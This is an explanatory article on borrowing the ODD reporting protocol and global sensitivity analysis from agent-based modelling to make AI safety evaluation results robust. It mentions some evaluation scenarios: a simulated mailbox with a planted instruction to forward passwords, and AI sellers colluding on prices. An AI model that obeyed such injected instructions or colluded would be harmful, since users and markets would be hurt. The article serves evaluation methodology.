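# Using the ODD Protocol and Global Sensitivity Analysis to Report AI Safety Evaluations

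## What do agent-based simulations and AI safety evaluations have in common?

An agent-based model (ABM) is a computer simulation in which overall outcomes arise from the rules and interactions of many individual agents, such as households choosing where to live or birds in a flock. An AI safety evaluation is a test that estimates how often an AI system does something dangerous, such as helping with fraud or leaking a password. In both cases, someone runs a program that involves chance, usually many times, and reports a number. That number can change when someone alters a detail that nobody meant to study.

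Agent-based modellers have worked on this problem for two decades. They describe their simulations in a standard format, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which should let someone else rebuild the model. They also use global sensitivity analysis, which varies many settings together to estimate how much of the variation in the result each one explains. Evaluators could borrow both practices. So far this is mostly a proposal, and its merits depend on how similar simulations and evaluations are.

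### Schelling's segregation model

The economist Thomas Schelling built one of the earliest agent-based models without a computer. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he asked how much separation between two groups could come from individual choices alone. He scattered 138 counters of two kinds at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving 70 squares empty. If fewer than half of a counter's neighbours in the eight surrounding squares were of its own kind, Schelling moved it to the nearest empty square where at least half would be. Each move could leave other counters with too few neighbours of their own kind, so he continued until none needed to move.

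At the start, 43 counters were discontented. On average, counters of one kind had 53% of their neighbours of the same kind, and counters of the other kind had 46%, roughly what chance would give. At the end of one such game, these shares were five-sixths and four-fifths, although no counter had required more than half.

The counters are the agents, and the model's state is every counter's position at a given moment. The rules determine when a counter moves and where it goes, and the schedule determines the order in which counters take turns. The final share of like neighbours is an emergent outcome because no rule specifies it, and Schelling could find it only by playing the game through and counting.

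Today a program moves the agents. NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based models, includes a version of Schelling's game called *Segregation*, in which agents that require only 30% of their neighbours to be like them end up with about 70% on average. Such programs get their randomness from a generator that computes random-looking numbers from a starting integer, the seed. According to the NetLogo manual, the first three random whole numbers below 100 after seed 137 are always 79, 89 and 61, though only within one version of the software. Reusing a seed therefore repeats the entire run, while changing it produces a different run under the same rules.

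Since a single run may be a fluke, modellers do many runs and report the spread. Schelling did this by hand with a simpler game in which about 70 symbols move along a line. Different random starts most often produced six clusters, but results ranged from about five clusters averaging 14 members to seven or eight averaging 9 or 10.

He also had to settle matters that had nothing to do with his question. The order of moves is one. It is an implementation choice, a detail that someone must fix in order to run a study but that is not part of the question. Schelling played the same starting board twice, once working from the upper left corner and once from the centre outwards, and found that the order changed the particular outcome a great deal and its general character rather little. (He admitted that, working by hand and eye, he had followed no exact rule about order.)

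Other details of the same model matter more. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist's *The Math of Segregation* (2013), worried that sending an unhappy agent to the nearest vacant site instead of a random one seems to change the results dramatically in some cases. *The Schelling model of segregation*, a short note that accompanies another implementation, reports a similarly dramatic effect from changing how a household judges a possible new location. Without trying the variants, it would be hard to tell from the written rules that the order of moves matters little while the choice of destination can matter a lot.

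It can even be hard to tell which variant a program contains. Hayes wrote that unhappy agents in NetLogo's version jump to a randomly chosen vacant site, whereas NetLogo's own page says that they move locally until they find a free spot. The two descriptions differ on the very detail that worried Hayes, perhaps because the program changed or because one description is imprecise. For such cases, Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) advise in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*: "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does".

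### One test item, from prompt to headline rate

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a language model, called the target model, will help with fraud. The evaluator collects several hundred requests, such as "Write an email from a bank that gets the customer to reply with their password."

Before this sentence reaches the target model, the evaluator's software puts a system prompt in front of it. The system prompt is a standing instruction that might describe the model as an assistant at a marketing firm, or might just ask it to be helpful. The prompt is everything that reaches the model, including the system prompt, the task text and any instructions about format. The code that assembles the prompt is part of the scaffold, the software around a language model that builds its prompts,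 gives it tools and memory, and runs it in steps. A simple scaffold sends one prompt and collects one response. A more complex one lets the model issue tool calls, short structured commands to do things like search the web or send a message. The scaffold carries out each command, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again.

Suppose the response is a convincing email, followed by a warning that nobody should send it. A parser, a piece of ordinary code, extracts the part to be graded. If it keeps only the text between two markers around the email, it drops the warning. The extract then goes to a judge, who may be a person, but for hundreds of responses is more often an LLM judge, a language model prompted with grading instructions and asked to answer YES or NO. Another parser turns YES into 1 and NO into 0, and it needs a rule for answers such as "partly". The average over all items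 is the headline rate, such as the model complying with 12% of the fraudulent requests.

A configuration is one complete set of these choices (prompts, scaffold, sampling settings, judge, parser). Even a beginner's exercise involves many of them. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for writing evaluations, an evaluation consists of a dataset, a "solver" that produces the output and a "scorer" that grades it. The introductory example tests whether a model can tell that someone who left the room will look for an object in the wrong place. Its solver asks for step-by-step reasoning, collects an answer and adds a round of self-criticism, and then a language model does the grading. Neither the self-criticism nor the choice of grader is part of the original question about false beliefs. Inspect's run options add further choices, including limits on messages, tokens,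 turns, time and cost. These limits can affect safety results, because an agent that reaches its turn limit just before a harmful step may be recorded as safe.

### Why repeated runs differ

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is its score. Two candidates with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1 have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. At T = 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token. At any higher setting, the same request can produce a refusal in one run and a finished email in another, because one early draw ("Sure" or "Sorry") affects every token after it.

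Outputs often vary even at temperature 0, which should remove the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

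The responses differed because traffic on the server varied. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, and occasionally the difference is enough to make another token the most likely. When the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change also slowed processing, and in a separate test on a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

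Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can apply this remedy. Those who use a model through a company's service do not control the traffic, so they have nothing as dependable as NetLogo's seed. They may not control the temperature either. In its documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells users to leave the temperature setting out. Users can instead choose among five levels of "effort", which control how deeply the model reasons before it answers. The effort level is therefore another setting in the configuration.

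### What more runs cannot fix

Given a configuration c and everything random in a run, s, the program returns a result R(c, s). The average over many runs estimates r(c), the expected result under c, and the estimate improves with the number of runs. If the true rate is 12% and the items behave like independent draws, the standard error with 400 items is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or about 1.6 percentage points, and with 1,600 items it is half that.

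But all of those runs share the same c, so they give no information about r(c′), the result with another judge or system prompt. An evaluator could swap the judge and see the rate go from 12% to 20%, with very little statistical noise in either figure. Similarly, a thousand seeds of Schelling's game with the nearest-site rule would precisely estimate the result for that rule only.

Readers of these studies want broader claims, such as "mild preferences can produce strong segregation", with no movement rule specified, or "this model rarely helps with fraud", with no parser specified. Each claim requires r(c) to be about the same for every reasonable c, and usually nobody has checked this. Checking is laborious because the choices multiply. Five system prompts, three scaffolds, four judges and two parsers already make 120 configurations. Agent-based modellers know this problem well. In *Validation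 is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out that the work required for a sensitivity analysis grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

People can also disagree about which configurations are reasonable and what counts as an implementation choice. If the evaluator is asking about one company's chatbot, its fixed system prompt is part of the question, and varying it would change the question. If the evaluator is asking whether the model helps with fraud under whatever system prompt a customer might write, a result from a single system prompt answers very little of the question.

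### Where the likeness breaks down

Schelling could state his agents' rules in a paragraph because he had made them up. Critics of agent-based models object to such invented rules. Larooij and Törnberg recount that modellers have often assumed whatever rules seemed sensible to them, with no clear link to data or theory. But known rules make a result much easier to explain. For a version of Schelling's line joined into a ring, four computer scientists proved that the segregated blocks stay limited in size however large the population grows. Their proof, which Hayes explains in American Scientist, uses the fact that if each agent looks w places to either side and requires half of its neighbourhood to match, no agent in an unbroken run of w + 1 matching agents will ever move again.

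An evaluator cannot list the rules that the target model follows. Nobody wrote a rule by which it declines one fraudulent request and grants another. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training produced. If the developer publishes those numbers, the evaluator can copy the model and rerun it, but still cannot read its rules from them. If the model is available only through a commercial service, the evaluator cannot even copy it. A description of an evaluation can therefore be complete about every component except the most important one, the target model.

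The other big difference is that an evaluation studies the target model itself, and 12% is a measurement of that model, whereas a simulation stands for something else. A counter on Schelling's board represents a household, and a flawless simulation may still be wrong about real cities. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and differences in income. Even a good match with real data would not show that the simulation has the right mechanism, because, as Larooij and Törnberg note, several different mechanisms can produce the same large-scale pattern.

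Almost all readers, though, take the 12% as evidence about deployment, where the model will have different system prompts and tools, and some users will try again after a refusal. So an evaluation does involve an inference from an artificial setting to a real one, and the artificial part is everything around the model. A result from a configuration that no customer would use can be perfectly repeatable and still not help predict what customers will see.

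### Three kinds of evaluation

How much an evaluation resembles an agent-based model depends on what happens between the prompt and the score. The table compares Schelling's game with three cases.

| | Schelling's game | Single model with a judge | Single agent in a simulated environment | Several interacting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Positions on the board | The prompt | Message history, files, mailbox | Each agent's memory and the shared environment |
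| Rules | All known | Hidden in the target model and the judge | Hidden for the agent, known for the environment | Hidden for the agents, known for the environment |
| Schedule | Order of moves | One response, then one verdict | Turns, up to a limit | Who acts when, and who hears whom |
| Chance | Starting positions | Sampling, once per item | Sampling at every turn | Sampling by every agent at every turn |
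| Outcome | Share of like neighbours | Share of harmful responses | Share of runs with a harmful action | What the group does |

The fraud test is more like a written exam than a simulation. One language model, the target, responds to each item, and a second judges its answers. The target never sees the verdicts, and its answer to one item has no effect on the next.

In the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, a solver can be a single call to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns. Suppose the evaluator gives the target model a simulated office mailbox and asks it to deal with the day's messages, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward a list of passwords. The evaluator has to build a simulated environment, including what else is in the inbox and whether anyone replies. What the agent does on its second turn changes what it finds on its tenth. State and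 schedule therefore matter much as they do in Schelling's model, although with only one agent, nothing can emerge from interaction between agents.

An evaluator might have several target models act as rival sellers in a simulated market and watch for price-fixing. The models may fix prices without any of them proposing it in a message, so the evidence may lie entirely in how prices move. This evaluation is an agent-based model, except that the rules the models follow are hidden.

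Social scientists already build simulations of this type. Larooij and Törnberg review many of them, in which language-model agents act on a shared environment, typically have personas, and often have memories and plans. They warn that a pattern that looks emergent may not be, because the language model may be reproducing a phenomenon described in the scientific literature it was trained on. The same doubt would apply to the simulated sellers, since textbooks describe price-fixing at length.

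In those social simulations the agents stand in for people, so the modeller has to show that they behave like people. The evaluator doesn't have to show this for the sellers, as long as the question is what such AI systems would do in a market. If the evaluator adds another language model to play the human customers, that part of the evaluation is also a social simulation, and the evaluator has to show that the model behaves like human customers.

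## What does the ODD protocol require, and does it make models reproducible?

An ODD describes a simulation in seven elements with fixed names and a fixed order. It is unclear how often this is enough for someone else to rebuild the model without seeing its code, because very few people have published attempts to do so.

### Why modellers wanted a standard

Ecologists took up agent-based models widely in the 1990s but had no agreed way to describe them. A mathematical model's equations can usually be printed in full, but an agent-based model is a program with many parts. According to the 2020 update of the ODD protocol (Grimm et al.), authors did not know where to put each kind of information or how much detail to give, and their descriptions were often too incomplete for anyone to rebuild the model. The ecologist Volker Grimm and 27 co-authors proposed ODD in 2006 to solve these problems.

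In *The ODD protocol*, Grimm, Berger and colleagues (2010) checked all 54 publications that claimed to follow the protocol by December 2009. Three quarters followed it completely or got only one element wrong, while six papers (11%) omitted, mislabelled or misread at least four of the seven elements. Many authors did not say in what order their agents acted. Only 62% of the publications correctly used the element then called "Input", which was meant for outside data, such as rainfall records, that drive a model while it runs. Some authors listed their parameters there instead. The reviewers had helped to design the protocol and relied on their own judgement of each paper, so these percentages are rough.

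"The ODD protocol: A review and first update" (2010) concluded that the seven elements were sound but badly explained. It renamed some of them ("Input" became "Input data"), rewrote the instructions and added two concepts to the checklist in the fourth element. The 2020 revision addressed further complaints, including the serious one that many ODDs still lacked the detail needed to rebuild the model.

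### Schelling's game in seven elements

The current ODD instructions are in *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm, 2020). They require a lot even for a tiny model, as applying them to Schelling's segregation game shows.

An ODD opens with *purpose and patterns*. The purpose has to be a specific question, so "to explore segregation" is too vague. For Schelling's model, the purpose could be to test whether neighbourhoods separate even when every household would accept an evenly mixed one. Patterns are observations the author uses to judge whether the model is realistic enough for its purpose. They can be qualitative, as long as someone can check them. For Schelling's model, one pattern might be that households end up with far more neighbours of their own kind than they would by chance, as in many real cities.

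*Entities, state variables and scales* come next. The entities are the counters, which represent households, and the squares, which represent houses. The state variables are the minimum a modeller would have to save to stop the model and restart it in the same state. For a counter, these are its kind and its position. Whether a counter is content is not a state variable, because a modeller can work it out from the counters' kinds and positions. The requirement that half the neighbours be alike is a parameter, since it is the same for every counter and never changes.

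Most versions of the model have no stated scales, but Grimm suggests treating a square as an urban lot and a time step as the time a family takes to sell one house and buy another. The author must also describe the edges of the space, because a corner square has three neighbouring squares on Schelling's board but eight in a program that joins opposite edges.

The third element, *process overview and scheduling*, lists everything that happens in each time step. It covers who acts and in what order, which state variables change, and whether each change takes effect at once or only after everyone has acted. In Schelling's game every move takes effect at once, so it can make a neighbour discontented before that neighbour's turn comes. Schelling followed no exact rule about the order of moves, so nobody could complete this element for the games he played by hand. Anyone programming the game would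 have to choose an order, such as a new random order in each step, and should explain the choice.

The fourth element, *design concepts*, is a checklist of 11 ideas that equations and flow charts describe poorly. It is the only element not needed to rebuild the model. Its purpose is to make modellers take certain decisions consciously and to show readers the reasoning behind them.

| Design concept | What the author describes | Schelling's game |
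|---|---|---|
| Basic principles | Theories and ideas behind the model | Individual choices can produce an outcome that nobody sought |
| Emergence | Which results arise from behaviour and which the rules impose | The share of like neighbours emerges |
| Adaptation | What agents decide, and in response to what | Stay or move, depending on the neighbours |
| Objectives | The measure agents use to compare options | Share of like neighbours, which must reach half |
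| Learning | How experience changes the way agents decide | None |
| Prediction | How agents estimate the consequences of a decision | Only implicit: a counter moves as if its new neighbours will stay |
| Sensing | What agents know | Who lives around them and around each vacant square |
| Interaction | How agents affect one another | By changing neighbourhoods and filling vacancies |
| Stochasticity | Which processes are random, and why | Starting positions |
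| Collectives | Groups that affect their members | Clusters form, but have no behaviour of their own |
| Observation | Which outputs the modeller collects, and how | Average share of like neighbours at the end |

Emergence, stochasticity and observation matter most for reporting results, since they affect what a reader may conclude from a number. A result is not a discovery if the model's rules impose it, and random processes can impose a result without anyone noticing. Grimm gives the example of a modeller who decides when simulated people marry by comparing random numbers with real marriage rates. The simulated rates will then match the real ones because the modeller used the real rates as input. Authors should therefore explain why they use each random process as well as where.

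Under the observation heading, the author states which agents the figures cover, when the program recorded them, and whether they give only averages or also the spread. Schelling's final averages could include many counters whose neighbors are all of their own kind and others for which barely half are.

The table also shows how easily a description can go wrong. To explain adaptation, Grimm describes Schelling's agents as moving to a randomly selected location. The guide mentions the model only in passing, but its version omits Schelling's nearest-square rule, the detail that worried Hayes.

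The remaining three elements contain the details. *Initialization* gives the number of counters of each kind and how to scatter them over the board. *Input data* covers outside information that changes during a run. Schelling's game has none, so the author would use the standard sentence: "The model does not use input data to represent time-varying processes."

*Submodels* gives the full rules, equations and parameter values for every process in the schedule. Schelling's game has two submodels. One checks whether a counter is content, and the other finds it a new square. For the second, the author has to specify how to measure distance, which square to choose when two are equally near, and what to do if no vacant square is good enough. A reader who has to guess any of these may build a different model.

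### What the 2020 update added

The advice to describe the program rather than what you think the model does came from reading many ODDs. Nobody can keep an entire program in mind, so modellers tend to describe a simplified version that leaves out decisions they made while coding and then forgot. For example, someone who thinks of Schelling's model as "unhappy agents move" may never mention how the program finds them a new location.

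The 2020 update to ODD added patterns, an idea from pattern-oriented modelling, in which modellers use several observed patterns to choose a model's structure, test its rules for behaviour and set its parameters. Grimm and colleagues say that modellers should also list any patterns they considered essential beforehand but the model failed to reproduce. Otherwise, they could make any model appear to pass by choosing their criteria after seeing the results.

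The update also encourages authors to give a rationale in every element. This makes a model look less arbitrary, but it lengthens an already long document. ODDs are typically 5 to 10 pages long, and those for complex models can exceed 30 or 40. Many authors therefore put the ODD in a supplement, where reviewers may not read it carefully.

The remedy is a summary ODD for the main article. In the template *Summary ODD*, Grimm (2020) advises authors to write the full version first and ideally have others read it. The summary then describes the model in continuous prose, with the protocol's keywords in italics. One of his examples uses about a page of text and a table to describe a model of tigers in and around a national park. The model predicts how territories respond to prey and tiger density. Each step represents a month, and females add land until they have enough prey.

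Two other formats save effort on large or related models:

- In a nested ODD, a submodel that would need 10 or more pages gets a reduced ODD of its own, with its own purpose and patterns, process overview and submodels.
- In a "delta" ODD, the author of a modified model describes only what has changed. This works only if readers can easily get the original ODD. If they can't, the author should copy the relevant parts into a complete new one, with credit.

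Grimm and colleagues recommend linking the ODD to the code to resolve any ambiguities left in the prose. The simplest way is to use the same names for variables and procedures in both. BEEHAVE, a model of honeybee colonies, has its ODD and program in one file, with hyperlinks from each description to the code that implements it. Code alone is not enough, because it is hard to read and its behaviour can depend on software libraries, the operating system and the hardware. Authors should therefore also report which of these they used, including versions.

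An ODD describes the model, but not what the modellers did with it. Grimm and colleagues compare it to the "materials" half of a paper's materials and methods. The number of runs, the parameter values tried and the statistical analysis belong in a separate section on simulation experiments, for which they offer only a template. They decided against adding experiments to ODD, partly because people can run different experiments on the same model.

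Evidence of the model's quality belongs in another document, TRACE (for "transparent and comprehensive model evaludation", a blend of evaluation and validation). It records how the modellers developed, calibrated and tested the model, and it can include the ODD. Someone who reads only the ODD may therefore know exactly how a model works but not whether anyone checked it against data.

Other researchers have extended the protocol. ODD+D (2013) adds questions about how simulated people make decisions, and *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) proposes additions for agents that are language models. ODD may also suit models that are not agent-based. Grimm and colleagues point out that only some of the design concepts are specific to agents, and modellers have already used the format for models built from matrices and differential equations.

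### Who uses it

To measure uptake, Grimm and colleagues searched the Scopus database in January 2019 for papers on agent-based simulation and counted how many cited either of the first two ODD papers. The number had risen steadily, but the share of papers citing ODD had grown significantly only in the life sciences, and the overall share had changed little since 2011. The review of the first 54 papers had also shown that papers citing the protocol do not always follow it.

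This is partly because economists and physicists seldom read ecology journals. The authors also blame the protocol itself. Newcomers found terms such as "state variable" confusing, and few used the guidance, which was in the supplement to a paywalled paper. Natural scientists complained that prose was too imprecise, while some social scientists objected that the separate elements broke up the story connecting a model's parts. A summary ODD helps only with the social scientists' objection.

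### Can people rebuild a model from its ODD?

This test can be strict or loose, depending on how closely the copy must match the original model. Modellers distinguish three levels of agreement: the same numbers, statistically similar distributions of results, or the same qualitative relationships, such as more prey leading to more predators. A copy can rarely reproduce the exact numbers, because programs differ in how they generate random numbers and round.

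*Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant exercise, from 2009. Researchers with little or no experience of ODD or NetLogo each took one of 18 models that someone else had built, rewrote its original description as an ODD, programmed it in NetLogo and tried to reproduce at least one main result qualitatively. This took between 2 and 12 working days, with an average of 5. The exercise is encouraging, but it did not test published ODDs, because the researchers wrote the ODDs themselves.

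The abstract reports success for 15 of the 18 models, although the paper's table lists 14 full successes, two partial ones and two failures. For eight models, the original description lacked key information, most often equations or rules. In three cases the replicators needed help from the original authors. Rewriting a description as an ODD systematically exposed such gaps, and participants who commented on it liked it for that reason. But nobody attempted the same models without ODD, so we can't tell from this exercise how much the format helped. Most of the models were also simple, whereas a later NetLogo replication of a detailed trout model took about six months.

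*Replicating complex agent based models, a formidable task* (Donkin, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) reports a less successful case. According to Grimm and colleagues in the replication paper, Donkin's team rebuilt a fairly complex model in NetLogo and could not match the original at any of the three levels. The team thought it had misunderstood key mechanisms because it lacked the original code. It then rebuilt its own NetLogo version on another platform, Repast, and again the results did not match. The team attributed this to differences between the platforms. NetLogo has many ready-made commands for agents' behaviour, which a programmer using Repast has to write from scratch. An online record of the project lists an ODD and flow charts among the documentation, but does not show how far either attempt relied on them.

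In the most direct test so far, *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models the complete ODD of PPHPC, a model of predators and prey on a grid, and asked for a Python program. Each language model made six attempts, without web search or the ability to run code. The researchers ran each working program 30 times, for 4,000 steps per run, under two sets of parameters. They then tested statistically whether the population sizes and energy levels could have come from the same distribution as those from a trusted NetLogo version.

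GPT-4.1 succeeded in all six attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in four and GPT-4o in none. Of the 102 attempts, 35 produced a program that completed the full runs, but only 20 of these matched the original. Three of the other 15 differed from the original only under the second set of parameters, which produces denser populations, so a researcher who tried only the first set would have accepted them.

Because GPT-4.1 succeeded every time, the ODD evidently contained enough information for at least one language model to succeed, and many of the failures probably reflect the limits of the other language models. All the language models tested date from July 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date. The result is also hard to extend to ordinary ODDs. The developers of PPHPC designed it for replication, and Fachada and colleagues regard its description as close to the best one could expect.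 The description had also been online since 2015, along with versions of PPHPC in other programming languages, so the language models may have been trained on it. A fairer test would use typical published ODDs of models that had never appeared online.

### Specifications that a computer can check

Nothing forces an ODD written in prose to agree with its program, and better instructions can't change that. If a modeller changes the code and forgets to update the document, both still look fine on their own. In *Transparent and Accessible ABMs with FODD*, presented in May 2026, Xanthopoulou, Prinz and colleagues try to prevent this by generating the program from the description. The modeller fills in an ODD-like form with menus and templates, and their tool translates it into NetLogo code using fixed rules, so the same form always gives the same code. The tool also flags empty fields and mismatches,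 such as a wolf in an action defined for sheep.

Only some elements are formal, meaning that the tool can translate them into code. These are the entities, schedule, initialization and submodels. The purpose stays in prose and produces no code, and input data has no section yet. For stochasticity, the tool lists the places where the model uses randomness, and the author adds the reasons. This is sensible because the reasons can't be worked out from the code alone.

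Xanthopoulou and colleagues have generated six working models without writing any NetLogo code by hand. They evaluated whether the tool could express these models, and they acknowledge that social scientists do not yet find its language for behaviour intuitive. Even when the tool works perfectly, it guarantees only that the description and the program agree, so if the modeller specifies the wrong rule, both will contain it.

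*VISA* (He, 2026) abandons the ODD structure. It argues that many ODD items are absent or redundant in classic models such as Schelling's, and the "none" in the table above partly supports this. A VISA description consists of eight tables that cover, among other things, the agents, their variables, what they can sense and when they act. Nineteen rules check the tables against each other. For example, one requires every function to appear in the schedule, and another forbids an agent to use information it cannot sense. A language model can fill in the tables, check them and write the code.

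He tested VISA on three models by other people. Two were NetLogo models, which he rebuilt in Python, checking only whether they showed the same qualitative patterns as the originals. In one, wolves inherit the length of their stride. When longer strides used more energy, the average stride shrank from 1.0 to about 0.78, and when they used no extra energy, it grew to about 1.18. The Python version reproduced this reversal, but only roughly matched the change in the sheep's stride.

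The third model, which simulates contacts between people in a care home for the elderly, passed all 19 rules, yet He could not rebuild it. Its results depend heavily on how people walk around, which a commercial software library controls, and some of its data were unavailable. The tables showed exactly where parts were missing. So far, He has not compared VISA with ODD, and proposes an experiment in which independent teams would rebuild the same model, some from VISA tables and others from a prose description.

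## How do agent-based modellers test whether a conclusion survives changes in detail?

A complete ODD lists every detail the modeller had to specify, but it doesn't show which ones the conclusion depends on. To find out, modellers change the details and run the model again. This is called sensitivity analysis. Nobody can try every possible change, so the hard part is choosing which ones to try.

### Changing one factor at a time

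A factor is a choice that the modeller varies, and its levels are the options the modeller tries. In one-at-a-time analysis, the modeller picks a baseline, changes a single factor, records the result, and restores the baseline before changing the next factor. With Schelling's game, the modeller might lower the required share of like neighbours from 50% to 40%, then return it to 50% and raise the number of empty squares from 70 to 100.

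Changing one factor at a time takes few model runs and is easy to explain, but it can miss important factors, depending on the baseline. Suppose a model has two factors, X₁ and X₂, which can each be 0 or 1, and its result is Y = X₁ × X₂. From the baseline (0, 0), changing either factor to 1 leaves Y at 0. The modeller would conclude that neither factor matters, although changing both gives Y = 1. From the baseline (1, 1), changing either factor to 0 takes Y from 1 to 0, so each seems to control the result completely.

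The problem comes from an interaction, which is the difference between the joint effect of two factors and the sum of their separate effects. Starting from (0, 0), changing either factor alone has no effect, but changing both raises the output by 1, so the whole effect is interaction. A one-at-a-time analysis cannot detect it because it never changes two factors together.

More factors make this worse. According to Lee, Filatova and colleagues (2015), in *The Complexities of Agent-Based Modeling Output Analysis*, a one-at-a-time analysis of ten factors covers only 0.25% of the space of possible settings. If each factor can range from −1 to 1 and the baseline is in the middle, the possible settings form a box, and every setting tried lies inside the largest ball that fits in it. With two factors, the ball is a circle that fills 79% of a square. With ten, it fills only 0.25% of the box, because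 almost all the volume of a ten-dimensional box is towards the corners, where several factors are far from the baseline at once. The analysis covers even less than the ball, since the settings tried all lie on ten lines through its centre.

### Dividing up the variance

Global sensitivity analysis does change factors together, over their whole plausible range. It usually measures variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and gives each factor Xᵢ two indices:

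Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors but Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

E stands for an average, Var for a variance, and the vertical bar means "given". For the first-order index, Sᵢ, the modeller fixes Xᵢ at each level in turn, averages the result over all the other factors, and measures how much this average changes between levels. The index is the share of the variance that Xᵢ explains on its own. For the total-order index, S_Tᵢ, the modeller fixes every factor except Xᵢ and measures how much the result still varies. This index is the share of the variance that Xᵢ explains on its own and through all its interactions with other factors.

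If the factors in the earlier example, Y = X₁ × X₂, are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, Y is 1 in one case out of four. Its mean is therefore 1/4 and its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. When X₁ is 0, the average of Y is 0, and when X₁ is 1, it is 1/2. Both averages are 1/4 away from the overall mean, so their variance is 1/16, and S₁ = (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3. By symmetry, S₂ is also 1/3. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between X₁ and X₂.

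To find the total-order index of X₁, we fix X₂. If X₂ is 0, Y is always 0 and has no variance. If X₂ is 1, Y equals X₁ and has a variance of 1/4. The average of the two variances is 1/8, so S_T₁ = (1/8) / (3/16) = 2/3, which is 1/3 from X₁ alone plus 1/3 from the interaction. The two total-order indices add up to 4/3 because both include the interaction.

A modeller can safely fix a factor anywhere in its range if its total-order index is zero, but not if only its first-order index is zero, because the factor may still affect the output through interactions with other factors.

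The indices also depend on how likely each level is. The next table repeats the calculation with other probabilities that a factor equals 1.

| Probability that each factor is 1 | First-order index of each | Share due to the interaction | Total-order index of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The formula for Y is the same in every row, but the interaction explains 82% of the variance in the first row and 5% in the last. An index therefore depends on both the model and the ranges and probabilities chosen for its factors, and a report that omits these is hard to interpret. The calculation also assumes that the factors vary independently. If they don't (say, because one rule works only with certain parameter values), first-order indices still make sense but total-order indices become harder to interpret.

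### Getting by with fewer runs

Modellers estimate the indices from a sample of the possible combinations of levels, because a full factorial design, which runs every combination, soon becomes impossible as factors are added. Fifteen factors with five levels each have about 30 billion combinations.

Morris screening uses relatively few runs to find the factors worth studying. The modeller starts from a random setting and changes one factor at a time, keeping each change, until every factor has changed once. For k factors, this path takes k + 1 runs and gives one effect per factor. Repeating it from r random starting points takes r(k + 1) runs, so 20 paths through ten factors take 220 runs.

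The average size of a factor's effects, ignoring their signs, indicates how important the factor is. A large spread means the effect depends on the factor's own starting value, the other factors, or both. In the example, changing X₁ has no effect when X₂ is 0 and an effect of size 1 when X₂ is 1. The average size is about 1/2 and the spread is large, so the modeller would keep both factors for further study. But Morris screening doesn't give shares of the variance or identify which factors interact.

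Sobol estimation estimates these shares from model runs. In a common version, the modeller draws two independent lists, A and B, of N random settings each. For each factor, the modeller then copies A but takes that factor's values from B. With k factors, that makes k + 2 lists and N(k + 2) runs. Each setting in A can differ from its copy only in that factor, so half the average squared difference between their results, divided by the total variance, estimates the total-order index. In the example, the two results differ only when X₂ is 1 and the two values of X₁ differ. This happens a quarter of the time, and half of that is 1/8, as before. Each copy takes only that one factor's value from the matching setting in B, so the covariance of the copy's results with B's (how far they rise and fall together), divided by the total variance, estimates the first-order index.

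Calculating only the total-order indices takes N(k + 1) runs, because the runs for list B aren't needed. N is usually large, and Lee and colleagues put it above 1,000. Calculating both indices for ten factors would then take more than 12,000 runs, or over eight days on one computer if each run takes a minute.

Surrogate models, which predict a simulation's results without running it, reduce the computation needed. Fonoberova, Fonoberov and Mezić (2013), in *Global sensitivity/uncertainty analysis for agent-based models*, studied an agent-based model of citizens who turn to crime when their grievance exceeds their perceived risk of arrest by more than some threshold. They ran the model at a limited number of settings, fitted a surrogate to the results, and calculated the indices from the surrogate's predictions. The surrogate, a form of regression that bases its predictions on similar settings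 already run, is many orders of magnitude faster than the agent-based model.

Fonoberova and colleagues write that the number of runs no longer depends on the number of factors. That is true of calculating the indices, but a surrogate with more factors will usually need more runs to predict accurately. The modeller should check the surrogate's predictions against runs that were not used to fit it. Otherwise the indices may describe the surrogate accurately but not the original model.

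### Separating the factors from luck

If a modeller runs two configurations once each and gets different results, the difference may come from the factors or from the seeds. The total variance has two parts:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | c]) + E[Var(R | c)]

The variance of a run's result R has two parts, Var(R) = Var(E[R | c]) + E[Var(R | c)], where c is the configuration. The first part is the variance between the configurations' expected results, which the factors explain. The second is the average variance between runs of the same configuration, which is noise. To estimate the noise, the modeller runs each configuration with several seeds. The average of m runs still contains 1/m of the noise, so the modeller subtracts that from the variance between the configurations' averages. For example, if the averages of five runs have a variance of 10 across configurations, and runs of the same configuration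 have a variance of 20, then 20/5 = 4 of the 10 is noise and the factors explain the other 6.

The modeller can also treat the seed as a factor. The seed's total-order index is, by definition, the share of the variance that remains when all the other factors are fixed, so it equals the share due to noise.

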